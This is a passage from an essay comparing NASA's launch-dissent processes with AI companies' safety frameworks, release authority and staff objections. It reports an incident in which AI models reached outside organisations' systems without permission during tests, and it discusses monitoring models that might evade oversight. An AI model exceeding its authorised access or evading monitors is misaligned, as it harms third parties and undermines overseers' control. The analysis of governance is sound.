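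Griffin's view of his role was close to Weber's. "Advisors advise", he told reporters, and the administrator has to decide. If NASA flew only when everybody agreed, he said, it wouldn't need an administrator, because it would just be making sure nobody was unhappy. But he also said he "desperately" wanted to hear about any flaws in his reasoning, and he had sat through the review. Aldrich and Moore, by contrast, never had the chance to weigh Thiokol's objection.

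### What the two men wrote, and why they didn't appeal

Each board member had to sign a certificate that included the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". O'Connor and Scolese crossed out those words and wrote notes instead (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Scolese's note began, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle." He added that he wouldn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the station. O'Connor also wrote that he was no-go because the vehicle might be lost, but that he concurred with proceeding and wouldn't appeal against the administrator's acceptance of the risk.

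Reporters found this hard to follow, and one asked for a version that his next-door neighbour would understand. As heads of safety and engineering, the two men judged that the ramps didn't meet the standard and that NASA should fix them before flying. But they accepted that somebody with wider responsibilities could choose to risk the vehicle, and they said in a joint statement that they believed the crew could return safely.

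O'Connor had another reason not to appeal. An appeal would normally have gone to the administrator, but Griffin had already heard the arguments at the review and formally accepted the risk there. O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no to make sure the decision was made at the highest level, and that once it had been, he wasn't going to "lie down in the flame trench or throw my badge down".

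Discovery launched on 4 July 2006, after two weather delays. Small pieces of foam came off the tank, but none did serious damage, and Discovery landed safely on 17 July. Both sides had expected this result, so it couldn't show whether the ramps had deserved their rating. The harmless first atomic test was inconclusive for the same reason. The shuttle fleet flew 20 more missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost no more crews.

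### NASA's formal dissent process

The procedure that O'Connor chose not to use now has the name "Formal Dissent". NASA's governance handbook gives someone who has doubts about a decision three choices. They can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The last is for a decision that they think is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. It then works as follows:

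1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it through the process. They must give a clear rationale, and "vague or unyielding opposition" isn't enough.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, along with their own positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management, which decides.
4. If the dissenter is dissatisfied with the outcome or the way managers reached it, they can appeal level by level as far as the administrator. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing at any level.
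5. Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

Hyde and colleagues add that the engineering or safety authority guides the dissenter through these steps and makes sure someone documents the result. NASA forbids retaliation. It also discourages staff from threatening formal dissent to delay a decision, or continuing a dispute after a suitable level of management has settled it.

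NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older training document, lists complaints that don't qualify as dissenting opinions, including "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." By that test, O'Connor and Scolese's objection was serious but did not warrant an appeal.

The process would have helped Boisjoly, because Thiokol's managers couldn't have settled the matter by themselves and Aldrich would have received the engineers' case in their own words. But a dissenter still has to ask for the process, and nobody on the call spoke up when NASA invited objections. An appeal through several levels of management can take longer than the twelve hours that were left, and none of the listed steps automatically halts the work in the meantime. Everyone who rules on the dissent also works for NASA.

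It is hard to tell how often the process changes a decision. The training document mentions numerous successes, but *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found few public examples of a channel that led to change. Fear may also keep people from using the process. *Flying* reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees signed a letter of "formal dissent" against cuts and other changes at the agency, and complained of a culture of fear. The handbook was due to expire in June 2025, according to NASA's list of directives. NASA extended the interim project rules, which also contain the process, to January 2026 while it prepared a new edition.

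### Artemis II's heat shield

A similar dispute preceded Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. In 2022 the Orion capsule from the uncrewed Artemis I flight returned with unexpected damage to its heat shield. The shield's outer material is designed to char and wear away, but gas built up inside it, and pieces cracked and broke off. NASA had already installed a nearly identical shield on the capsule for Artemis II.

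NASA chose to keep the shield and change the route home. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent. On the new route the capsule wouldn't rise as high, which engineers expected to prevent the build-up of gas. Tangermann reports in *Experts Warn That There’s Something Wrong With the Moon Rocket* that Bill Nelson, then the administrator, announced in December 2024 that NASA had decided "unanimously".

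The best-known objections came from former employees. Wattles (2026), in *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw*, reports that Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, called the plan "crazy" and spent months trying to persuade NASA's leaders. Dan Rasky, another NASA veteran, thought that a shield losing large pieces was already close to failing. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the damage, called the shield "deviant" but believed NASA understood the problem. NASA argued, as Griffin had in 2006, that a new design would bring its own uncertainties. Before the flight, Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, expressed "full confidence" in the shield, BGR reported.

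NASA therefore heard the objections and went ahead without replacing the shield. Published accounts don't make clear whether anyone still working at the agency filed a formal dissent. Nelson's word "unanimously" described the people who made the decision, and former employees such as Camarda had no vote.

The capsule splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. That October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. Inspectors counted nine places where charred material had come away, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). The new route reduced the damage, as NASA had predicted. This counts more strongly than a safe landing alone against the view that NASA had misunderstood the cause, but it can't show how close to failure the shield would have come if the prediction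 had been wrong.

### Does one no-go stop a launch?

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the launch poll as a model for AI companies because "One no is enough". That is roughly true of the final countdown, when a controller who reports a problem can normally hold the clock until the team has dealt with it. But managers decide whether to fly at all in an earlier review, where they can overrule a no-go. Two of NASA's most senior technical officials said no-go to STS-121, and it flew. The shuttle programme's manager, Wayne Hale, could recall at least one previous review with a no-go recommendation.

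Some launch rules are only advisory. On the night before Challenger's flight, the weather in the booster recovery area was outside the published limits. Those limits were advisory, so Aldrich considered them and went ahead with the launch.

A no-go at a review can be understood as a demand that someone more senior decide. Hale told reporters that the risk from the ramps was too great for a programme manager to accept alone, so he passed the decision up to Griffin. The no-gos also left a written record of who objected and who overruled them, which gave Griffin a strong reason to explain himself. He did so in public two weeks before the launch.

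A real veto might have been less effective than it sounds, and it is safest with someone whom the project can't reward or punish. Thiokol had something close to a veto in 1986, since Hardy said that he wouldn't launch against its advice. NASA's managers could then launch only by getting Thiokol to change its mind, and Thiokol's managers had a large contract to protect. If Hardy's superiors could have overruled Thiokol openly, the engineers' objection might have reached Aldrich intact.

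Griffin's complaint about unanimity is also partly fair, since a large board that had to agree unanimously would block many safe launches. But blocking a shuttle launch usually only delays it, and a delay may do much less harm than the loss of a crew.

### People who did not volunteer

O'Connor and Scolese gave way because they thought the crew could get home. The agency owns the vehicle, and its administrator can answer to Congress for losing it. Risking the crew's lives is different, but astronauts are trained volunteers who can learn about the dangers and refuse to fly. Reid Wiseman, who commanded Artemis II, knew about the damaged heat shield and said publicly that the new route would make it safe.

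Volunteers can consent only to risks they know about. Challenger's crew had agreed to fly in a dangerous machine, but they hadn't accepted the specific danger that NASA's managers had argued about the night before the launch, because nobody told them about Thiokol's objection. The Presidential Commission found that the crew should also have been told how much ice was on the launch pad, which had made their emergency escape route hazardous.

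People outside a project are in an even weaker position. They haven't agreed to the risk, they usually can't leave, and nobody has prepared a rescue for them. If a company released an AI system that could cause deaths around the world, its leaders couldn't use Griffin's main argument, because the public would have no refuge comparable to the space station. O'Connor's reason for not appealing wouldn't apply either, so a chief safety officer who followed his reasoning would have to keep objecting.

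American spaceflight does protect bystanders, without relying on the project's own judgement. Military range safety officers at Cape Canaveral, who were outside NASA, had full authority to stop a flight by destroying a rocket that threatened populated areas, whatever the people flying it wanted. When Challenger broke apart, its two boosters kept flying, and an Air Force officer blew them up.

The United States also sets limits on public risk in advance. For a commercial launch, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000. A system that could kill all eight billion people would meet that limit only if the chance of that happening were below about 1 in 80 trillion, and no safety argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. Regulators can be this strict about rockets because the public loses little when a rocket doesn't launch. Someone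 who wants a looser limit for a more useful system would have to show that the people bearing the risk will share in the benefits, which launch reviews were never meant to assess.

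## Written rules inside AI companies

When Griffin overruled two no-gos in 2006, NASA already had a procedure that showed who had objected and who had answered. AI companies began writing their own procedures in 2023. These safety frameworks are published rules on which dangers a company tests for and who decides what to do about the results. The first frameworks were voluntary and some laws now require them, but companies can rewrite them at will. Anthropic published eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026.

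### The argument over Critical models

In late 2023, OpenAI's staff discussed a draft that rated each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical. A critical model might help an expert create a new pathogen as deadly as the worst known ones, or break into any well-defended computer system without human help.

Saunders, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalls that the first draft left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be Critical. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether OpenAI might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing High or Critical models unless it could first reduce the risk.

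OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop a model further only if that risk was high or lower.

The executive's question was reasonable, since a model that finds security flaws could also help people repair them. But leaders eager to release a particular model are badly placed to judge whether it deserves an exception, which is a good reason to settle the rule beforehand.

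Saunders gave OpenAI credit for the commitment, but he was uneasy that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, would decide whether a model had become safe enough. A new Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, would only make recommendations. OpenAI added that leadership could decide without the group, which could not "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging discussion. The board of directors could reverse the leadership's decision. Saunders saw no clear role for anyone outside the company.

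OpenAI illustrated the process with two imaginary cases, one about persuasion and one about hacking. In both, the advisory group accepts the evidence of danger, the leadership agrees, and the board doesn't intervene. OpenAI gave no example in which the group advises against a release that the chief executive wants.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced the earlier four levels with two, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm and needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has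 specified those safeguards.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to measure the remaining risk by repeating its danger tests on the model with safeguards in place. It later called that approach flawed and decided to assess each safeguard separately. This makes sense, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may pass the tests and still be dangerous once somebody finds a way around the refusals. But deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk takes more judgement than reading a score, so it matters more who decides.

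The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, still makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Several of the checks around that decision became weaker:

- In 2023 leadership was to consult the board when it appointed the advisory group. The 2025 version has leadership appoint the members and the chair without mentioning consultation.
- In 2023 the board was to get a monthly report and the relevant documents without having to ask. In 2025 OpenAI promised the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports.
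- In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its danger tests. In 2025 it promised outside testing if it thought a model warranted it and suitable testers were available.
- In 2023 reports and decisions were to be visible inside the company, with some redactions. In 2025 employees could ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

The 2025 version is stricter in other ways. It covers significant AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and it requires safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment of models with High hacking ability.

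The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions, while the board "may reverse a decision". After a restructuring in October 2025, the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases.

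### The clause on rivals

A company may promise to hold back a dangerous model and then see a rival release a similar one. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

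The requirement to stay more protective is useful because, if two companies both followed it, neither could use the other's cuts as an excuse to go lower. But a company that ignores such rules can still set a very low minimum for everyone else.

A meaningful increase is also hard to define. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by a tenth, and each considers its own contribution too small to matter, the risk will end up about 2.6 times as high as it started. Each company would be reasoning like Thiokol's engineers, who judged each damaged O-ring against damage they had already accepted.

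### The first Critical model

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework applies to smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable developments would undermine that reasoning. A dissenter could later cite such a development as a reason to reconsider.

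The second framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around human oversight. It did not change the chief executive's authority. For details of who decides, OpenAI referred readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The announcement followed the Hugging Face hack and early signs that the forthcoming Astra model had Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company as already rewriting the framework.

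OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new rule for stopping work. Automated monitors watch models during training and tests, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

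This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what Lund faced the night before Challenger's launch. It also gives ordinary staff something close to stop authority. However, a monitor's alarm triggers the pause, and OpenAI didn't announce a similar rule for an engineer who sees a danger that the monitors can't detect.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, its first model at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it described the protections that a model like Astra needs in the same announcement that said Astra had them. Adrian Kent had criticized the collider physicists for something similar.

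At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November, it reported that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, staff reported on what a model could do and whether its safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the decision. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in October 2024.

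If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to send their decision, the reports, and any internal or outside feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but neither body had to approve individual releases.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk.

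Kaplan told TIME magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors moved ahead quickly. According to TIME, Anthropic's new policy promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. Its leaders can therefore still choose to stop, but an employee can't cite the clarification as an obligation to do so.

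The Trust gained powers the same month. Under version 3.2, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and expect regular briefings. In an internal review, leadership controls what overseers learn and who checks the work. The new powers address both weaknesses, but none of them lets the Trust stop a release. The trustees can still enforce their views mainly by choosing different directors, which would probably take longer than a launch. In 2023 Anthropic also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

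Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers harm from models in internal use as well as public releases. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately and describes a review before internal deployment. It also includes an assessment of its argument by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude's assessment may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but Claude could have the same faults that the report is meant to rule out.

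### Reporting a breach and opposing a decision

In March 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them from retaliation. According to Anthropic, the new version adds more ways to report and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is a sensible addition, because someone who notices something odd often doesn't know whether it breaks a rule.

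OpenAI's employees can report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework, or concerns about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and correct any violation it confirms.

These channels suit an employee who discovers that somebody skipped a required test. They are less useful to one who thinks a release will be disastrous even though everyone has followed the procedure. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendation, so doing so isn't a violation in itself. At NASA, by contrast, someone can file a formal dissent against a decision that breaks no rule, and managers who reject the dissent must explain why.

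A company that loosens its commitments narrows what its staff can report. If a policy requires Anthropic to stop under certain conditions, an employee can complain that those conditions exist and the company hasn't stopped. If stopping is optional, the employee can only argue that stopping would be wise.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In the frameworks they published in 2025, the other large developers gave less detail about disagreements. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a listed danger level can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" has judged its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Google warned that some of its measures would be worth much less unless other developers adopted them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*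 (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a campaigning non-profit, commends Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to its framework.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The framework requires Meta to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one. OpenAI's clause on rivals at least requires the company to make a public announcement before it relaxes its safeguards.

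At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the decision. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Its employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

xAI relied more on numerical limits. In August 2025 it set a requirement that its models lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A number gives a dissenter something definite to point to, but this one would permit a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases. xAI also told employees that they could raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

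### Who holds which power

The table below compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's. The entries on who decides at Anthropic come from version 2.2, and later additions are dated.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group, whose chair makes its final decisions | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards, with internal and outside feedback |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
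| Who can stop it | The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee has a role in delaying releases | The board, through its general authority over management; the Trust chooses directors but has no veto over a release |
| Training | Critical models need safeguards during development; staff should pause after an uncleared security alarm (August 2026) | The company may pause whenever it thinks fit (April 2026) |
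| Internal deployment | Safety review required first (November 2026) | Review before internal deployment; Risk Reports cover internal use (August 2026) |
| What a dissenter may do | Ask for a summary of the group's advice; report a violation or a concern about how the company applies the rules | Report a violation or ask informally about one (March 2026), with protection from retaliation |
| Record of an override | OpenAI records the group's advice and publishes its reasons for a major release, but needn't disclose that leadership rejected the advice | The board and Trust received the decision and the feedback; no duty to publish internal dissent |

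### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company has built a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Its safeguards block 97 per cent of attempts to get that help. Four of the five safety reviewers oppose the release, because someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chief executive replies that the company will ban an account after five attempts, which cuts the chance to 14 per cent. The reviewers expect attackers to open new accounts.

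OpenAI would rate this model High. The Safety Advisory Group would receive one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group could recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The four reviewers would want the last option, but the chair makes the group's final decision. If the fifth reviewer were the chair, the group could recommend a release that most of its members opposed.

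Suppose instead that the chair agrees with the majority. The chief executive can reject the advice, decide that the account bans are good enough, and accept the remaining risk. The board could reverse that decision, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait while the board considers it. Other employees could ask for a summary of the group's advice and raise a concern.

A rival's release would make little difference unless the chief executive used OpenAI's clause on rivals, which requires the company to announce publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards. If the chief executive instead disagrees with the reviewers about whether the safeguards are adequate, OpenAI has to publish its reasons for a major release but not the disagreement. Leaders who want to avoid attention therefore have a reason to call the safeguards adequate.

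Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the same objection would have gone to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Read literally, the policy required both to approve, so the officer could have blocked the release by siding with the reviewers. That would have been a real check, although the officer was the chief executive's colleague and also had a stake in the company.

If both had wanted to go ahead, they would have had to show the reviewers' feedback to the board and the Trust first. The objection would then have reached people outside management before the release, which is an advantage over OpenAI's process. The objection to launching Challenger never reached Aldrich. But neither the board nor the Trust had to reply, and Anthropic could have proceeded once it had shown them the feedback.

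Under the 2026 rules, the trustees could also ask outsiders to review the Risk Report, who might test the fact in dispute, how easily an attacker can open new accounts. But a right to request a review is weaker than a right to hold the release until the review is finished, and the reviewers could no longer rely on the company's old commitment to stop if the safeguards proved inadequate.

### Whether the chief executive should have the last word

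The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also wants measurable danger thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

Saunders raises a related objection in his 2024 essay. By the principles he sets out, a chief executive with money and power at stake in a release shouldn't decide alone. He also argues that the advisers were vulnerable because, under the exit agreements OpenAI used when he left, the company could have dismissed a dissenting adviser and then pressed them to sign away the right to tell the public or the government about the dispute. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those agreements.

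OpenAI listed having a final decision-maker among the aims of its 2023 rules. Weber and Griffin would have agreed, since somebody has to weigh the advice and answer for the result. The rule against filibusters also lets leadership act quickly. This can help safety, because a chief executive who learns of a serious danger can stop a model without waiting for the group to finish its review.

These are good reasons to let the chief executive stop a release alone, but not to let the chief executive start one alone over the advisers' objections. A company could separate the two powers by letting either leadership or the advisory group hold a release, and requiring an independent body to settle any disagreement. Like a supermajority rule, this would delay some good systems but let fewer bad ones through.

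Anthropic argues that if a cautious company stops, a less cautious one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. It has also argued for flexibility because, after a year under its first policy, it concluded that rigid rules could lead to rushed tests. Zvi reports that Amodei has answered critics such as Calvin by pointing to costly decisions that Anthropic made anyway, including holding back its Mythos model.

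Those decisions show that leaders with discretion sometimes use it cautiously, but not that they or their successors would do so when caution meant giving up more. The argument from competition also depends on estimates about the rival made by the company that wants to continue.

Removing the override might achieve little by itself. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses the chair. If the group could block a release, leadership would have a stronger motive to appoint people who wouldn't. Leadership could also pressure the advisers, as NASA's managers pressured Thiokol. For a veto to work, the advisers would therefore need job protection, and someone other than the chief executive would have to appoint them.

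### Whether companies follow their rules

Companies sometimes admit that they haven't followed their own frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that weren't designed to provide the safety margin its policy required. It judged that none of this had created much risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff wouldn't have to rush them.

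Anthropic's disclosure of small breaches makes it more believable when it reports none. But Anthropic also judged how serious its own breaches were and then relaxed one of the rules it had broken. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released the first model held to that standard. The change may have been reasonable, but an outsider who checked only for compliance would have missed it.

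A rule may also assign work to people who are no longer there to do it. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to test models and warn the advisory group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the team still exists. The published rules don't show who is right, because the 2025 version refers to "our team" without specifying who belongs to it.

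It is even harder to find out what happened in a particular decision. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it published detailed test results but didn't say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether any member disagreed. The group may have been unanimous, or the chief executive may have overruled it. The framework and the announcement are consistent with either.

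Outside assessors working inside the companies could learn more. According to Zvi, the evaluation group METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Outsiders can evidently challenge an argument and still accept its conclusion, which makes their agreement more informative.

Assessors may still have trouble reporting what dissenters tell them. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning could therefore reach Apollo without becoming public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

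## What happened when AI company staff objected

Employees' warnings have mostly become public through resignations, open letters and leaked emails. But the first big dispute at a leading AI company began among its directors, and the employees sided against the directors who started it.

### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the six directors supported the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. In public, the board said little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reports about the board's reasons. Altman had allegedly misled one director into believing that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted to remove a third, Helen Toner. Sutskever had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he thought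 Altman had misled OpenAI's executives.

The directors doubted that they could trust what the chief executive told them. They were not objecting to a particular model, but a board with that doubt can't properly review a decision to activate any model.

About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to those who left. Within five days Altman was returning, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Sutskever was one of them, although by then he supported Altman's return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators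 information.

The board had used its strongest power when it dismissed Altman, but the decision lasted less than a week. It couldn't make people work for whoever replaced him. It had also given the staff almost no evidence, so they had to choose between a leader they knew and a vague accusation. Many of them owned shares that could lose value if the company collapsed.

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board, although people often assume that the staff of a dangerous project will be more cautious than its leaders. Transformer names four employees who apparently didn't sign the letter: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May.

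Nobody disputes the dismissal, the letter or Altman's return. What Altman told the directors is much less certain, because public accounts of it come mostly from unnamed sources and people involved in the conflict.

### Resignations and exit terms in 2024

Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against its models' dangers. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

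Kokotajlo also described a review body that seemed to have little effect, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft "deployment safety board" that was supposed to check new models for major risks before release. The Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, originally a New York Times article, reports his claim that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests after Bing behaved strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

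Leike resigned in May, the same week Sutskever left. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike said his researchers had struggled to get enough. He had disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". After they left, OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

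OpenAI's standard exit papers also included a promise never to disparage the company, which made it harder for departing employees to explain why they were leaving. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

The news site Vox reported on these terms in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms, and the company promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. The objectors won quickly and completely. They had documents to prove their complaint, and OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying any models.

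On 4 June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published what became known as the "right to warn" letter. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism, set up an anonymous way to report dangers, and support open criticism. They complained that confidentiality rules let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

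The signatories didn't ask OpenAI to hold back any particular system, but employees did object in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Fortune (2024) reported that many employees thought o1 wasn't ready, but Altman pushed to launch it to strengthen OpenAI's reputation as the leader in AI. OpenAI had rated o1's risk as medium, and its framework allowed it to release models with that rating, so the launch didn't obviously breach the framework. Fortune's article relies on unnamed sources, and "not ready" could mean anything from unreliable answers to unfinished safety tests.

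### A warning about monitoring

Some of the harm that employees had worried about happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models reached outside organisations' systems without permission during the company's tests.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to a New York Times report republished by DT Next, the executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said no additional security measures followed. Others told the newspaper that staff had asked about monitoring and security for months, and that the company had dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

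The New York Times had seen messages, which makes its account stronger than one based on memory alone. But the employees were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how senior they were or whether they suffered for speaking up. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article. A spokesman for OpenAI said that the company took any safety report seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

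OpenAI confirmed the most important part of the complaint in August, when it said that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and hadn't covered every test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such tests of its more capable models. The monitoring the employees had asked for is expensive, adding about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

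Nobody knows whether better monitoring would have prevented the summer's incidents. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company failed to understand it. Still, the executives' answer about the schedule didn't address whether the employees were right. The employees were in a similar position to the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing. They couldn't persuade anyone to pay for monitoring without evidence that the models were misbehaving, and they had no good way to get that evidence without monitoring.

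### The August pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune reported that this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and a former leader of safety teams, Sandhini Agarwal. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

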